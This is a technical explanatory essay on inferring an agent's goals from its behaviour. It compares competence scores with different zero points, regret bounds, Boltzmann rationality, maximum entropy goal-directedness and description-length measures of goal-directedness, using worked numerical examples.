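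A single lapse by the expert can also leave only trivial reward functions in the feasible set. Suppose there are two actions, and each candidate gives the first action the same reward θ in every situation and the second action 0. An expert who always takes the first action is optimal for every θ from 0 to 1, but one who takes the second action in just one situation is optimal only if θ is 0. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that an algorithm can't reliably learn the feasible set without checking the expert's action in every situation, which is impractical when there are millions. Tolerating small mistakes removes the problem in this example. With 1,000 equally likely situations and θ = 1, the expert with one lapse still scores 0.999 on the worst-case scale.

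### A gap between two bounds

To allow for mistakes, Lazzati and colleagues accept any reward function under which the expert's regret lies between two bounds, here called L and M:

L ≤ V\* − V(π) ≤ M

(The paper writes J for the value of a policy and U for the upper bound.) The paper calls the distance by which a reward function misses this range its "(non)compatibility". If both bounds are 0, this distance is the regret, which is 0.01 for the first candidate in the muffin example and 1 for the second.

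Adding a constant to every reward leaves the regret unchanged, but multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the regret by 10. So when L = 0, scaling any reward function down enough makes it fit. Suppose M is 0.1. The second candidate has a regret of 1, so it fails. Multiplied by 0.1, it gives 0 for the muffin, 0.1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Its regret is then 0.1, so it passes, although it represents the same preferences. Lazzati and colleagues keep every reward between −1 and 1, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because rewards that are scaled down stay within those bounds.

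Raising L above 0 can make matters worse. With L = 0.05 and M = 0.1, the second candidate still passes if its rewards are scaled to a tenth of their original size. The first candidate's rewards would have to be multiplied by at least 5 to reach a regret of 0.05, but they would then span at least 5, and the cap allows only 2. So these limits admit the candidate that makes the muffin a terrible choice and exclude the one that makes it nearly the best.

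A reviewer of an earlier paper, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, pointed out that doubling every reward doubles the (non)compatibility, even though the two reward functions should fit equally well. In reply, Lazzati and colleagues distinguish agents that actually receive a numerical reward from agents whose preferences someone has chosen to represent by numbers. A fixed tolerance is meaningful for the first kind. For example, if a shopkeeper's mistakes cost at most £10 a day, utility functions that count the shop's pounds are already on the same scale. For the second kind, they accept that a small enough scale brings any policy within any tolerance. They conclude that a fair comparison has to adjust each reward function's (non)compatibility for its scale.

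Dividing the regret by V\* − V(b) is one way to make that adjustment, and the result is 1 minus the competence score. Requiring a score of at least τ therefore means requiring

0 ≤ V\* − V(π) ≤ (1 − τ)(V\* − V(b)).

This is the additive test with L = 0 and an upper bound that scales with the utility function, so rescaling a candidate can no longer help it pass.

### Why two values are not enough

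Both papers also consider a multiplicative version, V(π) / V\*, for reward functions without negative values. This is the bare ratio again, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change it, but adding a constant does. The second muffin candidate has a ratio of 0, but rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0.9 represent the same preferences and give a ratio of 0.9. Unless the threshold is exactly 1, every reward function has an equivalent version that passes, as with the additive test.

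An appendix to the 2024 paper shows that no function of V(π) and V\* alone can be independent of both scale and position, unless it indicates only which of the two values is larger.

Paschos and Demange met the same obstacle with approximation algorithms and avoided it by also using the worst value, as the competence score uses V(b). Lazzati and colleagues instead keep the additive version because most reinforcement learning researchers use it and it is easier to analyse. Those are fair reasons for a theorist, but they don't help an observer who doesn't know the agent's scale.

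### Three options, six orders

Suppose an agent chooses x 60% of the time, y 30% and z 10%, and the observer sets τ at 0.6. An agent that chooses all three options is optimal only if they are equally good, so the feasible reward set contains only constant functions and is useless here.

Because the competence score ignores scale and position, the observer can set the best option at 1 and the worst at 0. This leaves one free number, t, for the option in the middle. If x = 1, y = t and z = 0, the agent's value is 0.6 + 0.3t. With the worst-case zero, this is also the score, so every t from 0 to 1 passes. A random choice among the three options is worth (1 + t)/3, so with the random zero the score is

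(0.6 + 0.3t − (1 + t)/3) / (1 − (1 + t)/3) = (0.8 − 0.1t) / (2 − t),

which reaches 0.6 when t is 0.8. The table gives the values of t that pass for each of the six possible orders. Its last column uses a default policy that always takes y.

| Utilities | Worst-case zero | Random zero | Default zero (always y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = t, z = 0 | every t | t ≥ 0.8 | only t = 0 |
| x = 1, z = t, y = 0 | every t | none | every t |
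| y = 1, x = t, z = 0 | t ≥ 0.5 | t ≥ 0.93 | none |
| y = 1, z = t, x = 0 | none | none | none |
| z = 1, x = t, y = 0 | t ≥ 0.83 | none | t ≥ 0.83 |
| z = 1, y = t, x = 0 | none | none | none |

Every utility function that passes with the random zero puts x and y close together at the top and z at the bottom. Far more utility functions pass with the worst-case zero. The observer can't rule out that z is the agent's favourite, although the agent picks it only one time in ten. If z = 1, x = 0.9 and y = 0, the agent averages 0.64 and a random choice averages 0.63, so the agent does barely better than chance. This utility function still passes because the agent's average is far above the worst option's utility of 0.

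The default zero would suit a canteen that serves y to anyone who doesn't ask for something else. The agent goes to the trouble of avoiding y 70% of the time, so if it is fairly competent, it must like y least, or no better than its least favourite. (If y were the best option, the default would already be optimal. The score would be undefined, but the agent does worse than the default, so the table counts this as a failure.)

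No utility function passes with both the random and the default zero. Two observers who use different zeros can therefore watch the same choices, both assume a competence of 0.6, and reach incompatible conclusions. One concludes that the agent likes y nearly as much as x or slightly more than x, and the other concludes that nothing is worse than y. Their assumptions differ because 0.6 stands for a different amount of success on each scale. An observer who bases τ on the agent's record in other tasks has to use the same zero that was used to measure that record.

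The worst-case set always contains the set for any other baseline at the same τ, because lowering the zero raises every score below 1. Raising the worst-case threshold doesn't make the two sets match, because the threshold needed differs between rows. A worst-case threshold of 0.84 gives the same cutoff as the random zero in the first row, t ≥ 0.8, but matching the random zero's cutoff in the third row takes a threshold of about 0.86.

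### A goal and its opposite

Reversing the sign of a utility function U swaps its best and worst policies. If V<sub>min</sub> is the value of the worst policy under U, the observed policy's score under −U, with the worst-case zero, is

(−V(π) + V\*) / (−V<sub>min</sub> + V\*) = 1 − (V(π) − V<sub>min</sub>) / (V\* − V<sub>min</sub>).

The scores under U and −U therefore sum to 1. In the three-option example, the agent scores 0.75 if x = 1, y = 0.5 and z = 0, and 0.25 if the order is reversed.

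For τ up to 0.5, at least one goal in every such pair passes, however odd. For example, anyone who walks to work scores at least 0.5 either on stepping on as many cracks in the pavement as possible or on stepping on as few as possible. A walker who ignores the cracks may score close to 0.5 on both, so with τ at 0.4 the observer would have to keep both goals. If τ is above 0.5, at most one goal in each pair passes.

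When the zero point is the value of random choice, reversing the utility function changes the sign of V(π) − V(b) while the denominator stays positive, so the policy either beats random choice at one goal and loses to it at the other, or matches it at both. If τ is above 0, a goal and its opposite therefore can't both pass. An inattentive walker who steps on as many cracks as a random one scores 0 on both goals and fails both. The two scores can differ in size. With x = 1, y = 0.8 and z = 0, the agent scores 0.60, and with the signs reversed it scores −0.40.

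If a utility function gives every policy the same value, the score is undefined. But an observer who multiplies out the fraction and checks whether V(π) − V(b) ≥ τ(V\* − V(b)) gets 0 ≥ 0, so both the function and its negation pass. The observer should exclude such functions by hand, because they provide no information about what the agent wants.

### Adding two goals together

With a fixed baseline policy, such as random choice, the sum of two utility functions that pass also passes. The multiplied-out test is

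V(π) ≥ (1 − τ)V(b) + τV\*.

If π passes this test under each of two utility functions, it also passes under their sum. This follows from adding the two inequalities. The values of π and b add up because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The best value under the combined utility function can't exceed the sum of the two separate best values, because one policy now has to serve both goals. The right-hand side for the combined function is therefore no larger than the sum of the two right-hand sides, and the inequality still holds. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number never affects the test. These two properties make the set of utility functions that pass the test a convex cone.

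Equivalently, the test requires the agent's policy to be at least as good as any gamble that hands the task to another policy with probability τ and to the baseline with probability 1 − τ. Each alternative policy contributes one linear inequality. In the three-option example, it is enough to check the policies that always take x, always take y and always take z. For larger finite problems, standard linear programming software can find the extremes of the set, such as the lowest utility that y can have when x = 1 and z = 0.

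With a worst-case zero, the sum may fail, because the two goals can have different worst policies. Suppose an agent always takes x and never takes y, v or w:

| | x | y | v | w | Agent's score, worst-case zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Second goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

With τ at 0.6, each goal passes, but their sum fails. Each goal has a disaster worth −2, but no option is a disaster for both, so the sum's worst value is −2 rather than −4. The missed opportunity y, however, counts in full for both goals.

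An assistant that can't decide between two goals that fit the observed policy might compromise by serving their average. If the baseline is fixed, the agent is also competent at that average by the observer's own standard, but it may not be if zero is set at the worst case. The additive test can fail in the same way if L is above 0. Suppose the cake beats the muffin by 0.1 under one reward function and the soup beats it by 0.1 under another, with the remaining food tied with the muffin each time. The regret under their average is then only 0.05.

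### Testing candidates on real data

Since the compatible set usually has infinitely many members, no program can list them one by one. Lazzati and colleagues instead test whichever reward function someone proposes. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in three steps:

1. It explores the environment to learn where each action leads, before it knows which reward function it will have to test.
2. It estimates V(π) by averaging the proposed rewards over recorded runs of the expert, and V\* by planning with what it learned from exploring.
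3. It accepts the proposal if the estimated (non)compatibility is at or below a threshold.

They prove that the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of situations if the rewards and the environment's rules are linear functions of a known list of features. Even under this strong assumption, the feasible reward set can't be estimated efficiently.

A competence test would also need the baseline value V(b). The same exploration could provide it, since the worst policy for a reward function is the best policy for its negative, and a random policy is easy to simulate. But dividing by a small V\* − V(b) magnifies any error in the regret, so candidate reward functions that give nearly all policies similar values are the hardest to judge.

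An observer who has only recordings of the expert may be unable to test a candidate reward function. In a proof by Lazzati and colleagues, the expert always takes the first of two actions, so the recordings never show where the second leads. The candidate gives the expert a total reward of 1. If the second action leads to the same place, every policy gets 1 and the regret is 0. If it leads somewhere better, the best policy gets 2 and the regret is 1. On the worst-case scale, the expert's score is undefined in the first case and 0 in the second. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest (non)compatibility consistent with the recordings and classify the candidate by each.

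### Goals that no threshold removes

An option that the agent never takes can make almost any preference fit. Suppose the three-option agent has a fourth option, w, which it never picks. The goal z = 1, y = 0.5 and x = 0 runs against the agent's habits, and the agent averages only 0.25. But if w is worth −k, the score with the worst-case zero is (0.25 + k) / (1 + k), which reaches 0.6 when k is 0.875. If the zero is a uniformly random choice among the four options, k must be at least 5 for the score to reach 0.6. The observer can conclude only that the agent either likes x and y or is very keen to avoid w. Real agents leave a great many possible actions untaken, so many goals can fit in this way. If the zero is the default policy that always takes y, the score stays at −0.50 however bad w is, because neither the agent nor the default ever takes w.

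Some other utility functions pass at every threshold. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, a utility function that gives 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for each that doesn't will give the policy a score of exactly 1, with any baseline that sometimes acts differently. The same method works for an agent that randomizes, if the utility function can depend on the random draw as well as the action. No utility function over x, y and z alone gives the three-option agent more than 0.9 with the worst-case zero or 0.7 with the random one. But if the agent draws a random number from 1 to 10 and takes x on 1 to 6, y on 7 to 9 and z on 10, a utility function that rewards following this rule gives it a score of 1.

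Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed policy.

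They also construct three pairs that fit any policy that doesn't randomize:

- A planner that ignores the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does.

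A competence threshold restricts the planner. It removes the third pair, in which the agent does as badly as possible at its own goal and scores 0 on the worst-case scale. The observer can also exclude the first pair, because its score is undefined. The second pair always meets the threshold, because its agent is perfectly competent.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a policy favours the wrong pairs. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and a short program can build each of the three pairs from the policy alone, so they are among the simplest explanations available. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would be longer. Simplicity can't determine the sign of the goal either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner reproduces the same behaviour and adds very little length. As with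 universal intelligence, the argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which they can't get from observation. A competence threshold is one such assumption, and it includes the choice of zero.

Adding an upper limit on competence does little to rule out contrived utility functions. If the observer requires a score between 0.6 and 0.7, a function that only rewards matching the observed policy fails, because the policy scores 1. But a slightly more complicated function can give 0.65 for matching the policy in one situation and 0.35 for departing from it in another. If the agent always meets both situations, the policy scores 0.65 on the worst-case scale, so this function passes.

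### Assuming the wrong competence

Suppose the three-option agent's true utilities are x = 1, y = 0.5 and z = 0, and its choices of y and z are mistakes. The agent then scores 0.75 with the worst-case zero and 0.50 with the random zero. An observer who assumes that the agent scores at least 0.6 would keep the true utility function when using the worst-case zero but exclude it when using the random zero.

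Assuming too much competence turns mistakes into preferences. With the random zero and the order x, y, z, the lowest utility for y that passes depends on τ as follows:

| Assumed τ | Lowest utility for y |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1 |

The more competent the observer believes the agent to be, the more they must conclude it wanted y whenever it took y. The true utility function drops out as soon as τ passes 0.5. At 0.7, exactly one function is left, with x and y equally good, and the observer could mistake it for the agent's precise goal. Above 0.7, no utility function fits, so the observer can tell that the assumption was wrong. An observer who knew the correct worst-case score of 0.75 but applied it to the random scale would get this result.

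Assuming too little competence keeps the true utility function among the candidates but weakens the conclusions. With τ at 0.3 and the random zero, y can have any utility from 0 to 1 when the order is x, y, z. Functions that rank z above y also fit, as long as z is worth no more than 0.5, so the observer can no longer tell whether the agent prefers y or z. Assuming too little competence is still usually safer than assuming too much. Lazzati and colleagues give similar advice for the additive test: an observer who is unsure of L and the upper bound should accept reward functions that miss the range by a larger amount.

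Even with the correct threshold, it isn't safe to pick one utility function from the set and maximize it. For example, with τ at 0.5 and the random zero, the utilities y = 1, x = 0.9 and z = 0 pass. A helper who adopts them will always choose y, whose true utility is 0.5. The agent averages 0.75 without help, so the helper makes things worse and does no better than a random choice.

Lazzati and colleagues explain that this risk exists even when the expert is perfect. The observations show that the expert's policy is good, but not how good other policies are, especially those that lead to situations the expert never visits. A reward function can make the expert's policy the only optimal one and still mislead, because learning algorithms usually find policies that are only nearly optimal under that function, and these can be terrible under the true rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a bound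 for an observer who knows nothing about the planner. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

Lazzati and colleagues identify one case in which a helper that maximizes the inferred rewards is guaranteed to do about as well as the expert. In this case, every nearly optimal policy under those rewards leads to nearly the same situations and actions as the expert's policy. The helper therefore does little more than imitate the expert, so it can't correct many of the expert's mistakes.

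## Narrowing the set of inferred utility functions

A competence threshold depends only on an agent's average result, so an observer who relies on it ignores which mistakes the agent makes and how often. The observer can rule out more candidate utility functions by assuming that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, by assuming that the goal is simple, or by observing more behaviour. A wrong assumption can also rule out the true goal.

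### When costly mistakes are rarer

A common assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The agent chooses uniformly at random when β is 0 and becomes more likely to choose the best option as β grows.

Suppose one of two options is worth Δ more than the other. The agent picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). This is also its competence score if the worse option is the zero. Random choice scores 0.5 on that scale, so moving the zero to the random policy gives

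2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) − 1 = tanh(βΔ/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If βΔ is 1.39, the agent picks the better option 80% of the time and scores 0.80 from the worst-case zero or 0.60 from the random one. A β of 0 is the random baseline itself, so assuming a positive β means assuming that the agent beats random choice.

Assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational rules out far more utility functions than a threshold does. The agent in the previous section chose x 60% of the time, y 30% and z 10%. With a threshold of 0.6 and a worst-case zero, four of the six possible preference orders remained. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the log of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals β times the gap between the utilities of those choices. It chose x six times as often as z, so β times the gap between x and z is ln 6, or 1.79. It chose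 y three times as often as z, so β times the gap between y and z is ln 3, or 1.10. With x at 1 and z at 0, y must be 1.10/1.79, or 0.61.

The precision comes from the assumption about how the agent chooses. If the agent takes y out of habit on three days in ten, 0.61 doesn't measure how much it likes y. Reversing the goal and making β negative fits the same choices, so the observer also has to assume that the agent isn't trying to fail. The observer can infer only the product of β and utility from the choices, because doubling every utility and halving β produces the same behaviour.

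### Misjudging β

Researchers often fix β in advance, commonly at 1, which can make an observer much too confident. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between x and y, and the observer initially considers two goals equally likely: x is better by 1, or y is better by 1. The agent takes x six times and y four times. Each choice of x multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by exp(β), and each choice of y divides them by exp(β), so the final odds are exp(2β) to 1.

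| Assumed β | Odds that the agent prefers x |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 |

If the true β is 0.2, the agent picks its favourite only 55% of the time, so ten choices are very weak evidence, but an observer who assumes a β of 5 treats them as nearly conclusive.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this matters. They simulated people moving through a grid of coloured squares and used a program to infer which of 1,000 candidate reward functions described how much each colour was worth to them. When the simulated people made many mistakes, assuming a β of 1 gave much worse results than first estimating β from behaviour under known rewards. Estimating β first worked about as well as using the true value. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it, so Ghosal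 and colleagues advise anyone without a good estimate to choose a low value.

They support this advice with a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. When the denominator is included, a candidate with the same best option but a wider gap between that option and the others fits the choices of a person who never makes mistakes better than the true reward function does, at any positive, finite β. The simulations support the advice better than this proof does.

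A low β can still reduce what the program learns when the program also chooses the questions. In one simulation, people were good at comparing two routes (β of 10) but bad at demonstrating one (β of 0.1). A program that assumed a β of 1 for both asked the wrong questions and learned less. Even when people are equally reliable at both, demonstrations are more informative only if β is high. At low β, comparisons are more informative because the person has just two options and the program can choose a pair that separates the remaining candidate utility functions.

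Ghosal and colleagues also tried this with seven people, using a demonstration interface they had deliberately made slippery. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but not with the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, and the method requires people to pursue an assigned goal first, which may be hard to arrange elsewhere.

### People who repeat the same mistake

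People often make systematic errors, which Boltzmann rationality treats as random noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who takes a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations with several kinds of irrationality, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. Some kinds of irrationality made the goal easier to infer when the observer knew about them.

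Adjusting β can only partly compensate for people's biases. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, programs given the exact bias often did much better.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the related argument that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from their behaviour. The paper's alternative model assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, so a person who makes a mistake once may make it every time. This model predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments, but the paper leaves reward inference to later work.

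Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a limit on how long the agent can think, and infer that limit together with the goal. Their model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred limits also tracked the chess players' skill.

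Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in the model of human error can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the bias. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. An observer who relies on the second result has to check that its assumptions hold, because a small modelling error does not by itself guarantee a small error in the reward.

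### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns this kind of noise model into a score for each utility function. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. Since the agent may pursue the goal well or badly, the measure needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy attains, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. Call these policies m. Then

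MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ (log m(D) − log 1/n)],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and m(D) is the probability that m gives to the option the agent takes.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. For each attainable expected utility there is exactly one such policy, and it is "soft-optimal". At every step it chooses as a Boltzmann-rational agent would, using action values that account for the randomness of its later choices. A single number, β, determines the policy, and the algorithm raises β while the model's expected utility is below the agent's and lowers it when it is above.

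β is in effect a scale of competence, with the random policy at 0, the best policy at plus infinity and the worst at minus infinity. Doubling all utilities halves β and leaves the prediction unchanged, so MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility.

For a choice between two options, the three scales compare as follows. (MEG is in natural logarithms.)

| β × Δ | Score, worst-case zero | Score, random zero | MEG |
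|---|---|---|---|
| −1.39 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the first row, which walks away from a piece of cheese 80% of the time, gets the same MEG as the mouse in the third row, which walks towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. But an observer who is looking for the agent's goal can't use a measure that gives every goal the same score as its opposite. One remedy, suggested in a footnote, is to make MEG negative whenever the policy does worse than a random one. The competence score of Everitt and colleagues is already negative in that case, since its zero is the random policy.

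For a fixed utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through V(π), because the other terms in the sum cancel from one step to the next. The measure adds information beyond V(π) when the observer compares different utility functions.

MacDermott and colleagues measured how MEG changes as an agent acts more randomly in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid with the goal in one top corner, the start in the other and a cliff between them. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square closer to the cliff. MEG for these rewards was 2.4 when the agent acted at random 10% of the time and 0.008 when it did so 90% of the time.

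They then enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and tested the best policy each time. A competence score would be 1 in all four cases. MEG was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. It mostly fell as the goal got larger, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so success at it is weaker evidence. (The paper describes the trend as a decrease and doesn't discuss the rise at the end.)

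When a neural network instead searched for the utility function with the highest MEG, the MEG it found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its moves better. An observer who keeps the goal with the highest MEG would therefore conclude that the agent wants only the nearest squares, even though any of the four would satisfy it. The search can also miss the best candidate. With a single goal square, it reached an average MEG of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the actual rewards.

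MEG also doesn't rule out contrived goals by itself. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions of certain variables, such as the agent's position, and not its actions. The observer has to choose those variables, and MEG may be misleadingly low if the observer omits one the agent cares about.

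### Requiring a simple goal

Contrived goals have long descriptions, because they have to contain the policy that they reward. Vanessa Kosoy uses this to define goal-directed intelligence. Her definition has three ingredients: a utility function U, a prior ζ (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment) and K, the length in bits of the shortest description. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

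K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here D(ζ) is the number of bits needed to describe the agent's beliefs ζ, measured as their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a universal prior that favours simple environments. "At least as well" means with at least as much expected utility under U and ζ. It must take at least g more bits to do as well as the agent than to state the agent's goal and beliefs.

Suppose the shortest program that plays chess as well as a certain machine has 50,000 bits, while the goal of winning and the relevant beliefs take 1,000 bits together. Then g is 49,000 for that goal. For the contrived goal of making exactly the moves that this machine makes, g is about 0, because stating the goal takes about 50,000 bits, including the machine's program. Indifference gives no higher g, because if every outcome is equally good, a program of a few bits does as well as the machine. Neither does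 the goal of losing, because very short programs lose at least as reliably as the machine.

One commenter doubted that this could work, since adding a few bits to any policy's description gives a reward function that rewards following that policy. The policy would then never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true of reward functions built this way, which is why they get a g near 0, but other reward functions can be much shorter than the policy.

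The definition needs no zero point, because it only compares which of two policies has the higher expected utility. But Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially the optimization power that Yudkowsky proposed, with random programs as the default. A policy scores highly if random programs would rarely do as well, and short programs are the most likely to be drawn. So the choice of complexity measure helps set a kind of baseline, as the choice of zero does elsewhere.

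The choice of reference machine has less influence here than in Legg and Hutter's measure. Changing the machine adds or subtracts a limited number of bits from g, whereas in their weighted sum the same bits are in an exponent. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters if g is 49,000, but if g is 50, it can determine whether the agent has a goal at all.

Kosoy also gives a version that penalizes the computing time and memory used to produce and run a policy. She first thought the penalty was necessary, since "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short description of the best policy, which would keep g close to 0. She later concluded that the simple version works too, because the best policy can be one that no program computes. The version with penalties is closer to real agents, but the observer has to choose how heavily to penalize each resource. Her list of open problems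 includes how hard g is to calculate, and K itself is uncomputable, so nobody can simply run this test on an observed agent.

Her most important conjecture for inferring goals is that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined goal and beliefs. More precisely, if two combinations of goal and beliefs both give a policy a large enough g, the best policy for one should be nearly the best for the other, so a helper could adopt either. She presented this conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's thesis, from his work with Mindermann, that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. She later wrote that the formal statement was probably false, although another version might hold. She didn't withdraw her conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce high intelligence.

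If no version holds, even a short list of simple goals can mislead a helper. A strong chess program might have a large g both for winning and for winning in few moves, but the best policy for the second goal would take risks that lose some games.

### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) also use description length, but they calculate a probability. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, that it is a device or that it is an agent. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn at a wall". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. They give the two explanations equal prior probability and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each action.

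In the experiments, a triangle moved through a maze with four coloured balloons. The observer considered four goals, one per balloon, as well as devices that reacted to the square ahead and the last move.

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation won by hundreds of millions to one.
- When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation won by about 940 to 1.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the agent explanation won by nearly 100,000 to 1.

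The detour gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, even though the agent was less competent. The balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule explained the long path badly. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent was a more plausible explanation than a device only if the observer allowed goals to change.

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Unlike in a Boltzmann model, a disastrous mistake is therefore as likely as a trivial one. Their basic model treats every ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With four actions and one best, random choice corresponds to an ε of 0.75, so a quarter of the probability goes to agents that do worse than chance at their own goals. As a result, the model gives some probability to a system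 wanting a balloon that it carefully avoids.

Their theory allows for all computable goals and devices, each weighted by description length. A device can contain a general planner plus a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. The same difficulty led Kosoy to consider computing time. Penalizing devices for computing time removes this limit but creates the opposite problem, because agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, so that a goal of ℓ bits has weight 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> instead of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. They offer this as an example of a correction and don't derive the factor of 2, so the dividing line between agents and devices remains partly the observer's choice.

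### More situations

An observer can also watch the same agent face different choices. Suppose the three-option agent can have y for certain or a lottery with an even chance of x or z. It takes y 90% of the time. In a second test, the lottery has an 80% chance of x, and the agent takes the lottery 90% of the time.

With a threshold of 0.6 and the worst-case zero, only the order x, y, z passes both tests. If x has utility 1 and z has utility 0, the utility of y must be between 0.5 and 0.8, whereas the original choices alone allowed any value from 0 to 1. With the random zero, the original choices required the utility of y to be at least 0.8 in this order, and no utility function passes all three tests. The observer can conclude that either the threshold was too high for at least one of the situations or the agent's preferences changed between them.

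Combining situations in this way assumes that the agent has the same goal and at least the threshold competence in all of them. People in the study by Ghosal and colleagues were much better at comparing routes than at demonstrating them, so one threshold for both would have been wrong. Adding situations also can't rule out the contrived goal of doing whatever the policy prescribes.

### Other people with the same goal

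Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, infer reward functions by observing weaker experts as well as an optimal one. The observer knows an upper bound ξ on how far each weaker expert falls short of the best, and keeps only the reward functions under which the optimal expert is indeed optimal and the others stay within their bounds.

In the simplest case, the best expert takes action A and a weaker one takes action B. The best expert shows that A is worth at least as much as B, and the weaker expert shows that the difference is at most ξ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding the weaker expert leaves a fraction 1 − (1 − ξ)² of the candidates consistent with the best expert. With ξ at 0.1, this is 19%, so the weaker expert appears to remove 81% of the candidates. With ξ at 0.5, it removes only 25%.

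The general result limits how much worse than the best an action can be. If the best expert never takes the action but a weaker one does, the limit is

ξ / (expected visits × probability of the action),

where the visits are those that the weaker expert makes to the situation, with later visits counting for less. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, the difference could otherwise be as large as 10. A weaker expert who always takes the action and has a ξ of 1 lowers this to at most 1. But if the expert visits the situation only once and takes the action a tenth of the time, the formula gives 10 again and nothing is gained. A second expert who behaves exactly like the first adds nothing either. The useful experts behave differently from the best one and do almost as well.

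The observer needs more data to obtain the extra restrictions. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is never easier than with one expert. It can be much harder if the weaker experts rarely take some actions, because estimating small probabilities takes many demonstrations.

The size of the reduction is misleading if the rewards have no fixed scale. An excluded reward function can pass once it is scaled down far enough, as with the regret bounds of Lazzati and colleagues. So for every reward function in the excluded 81%, a scaled-down version with the same preferences remains in the set.

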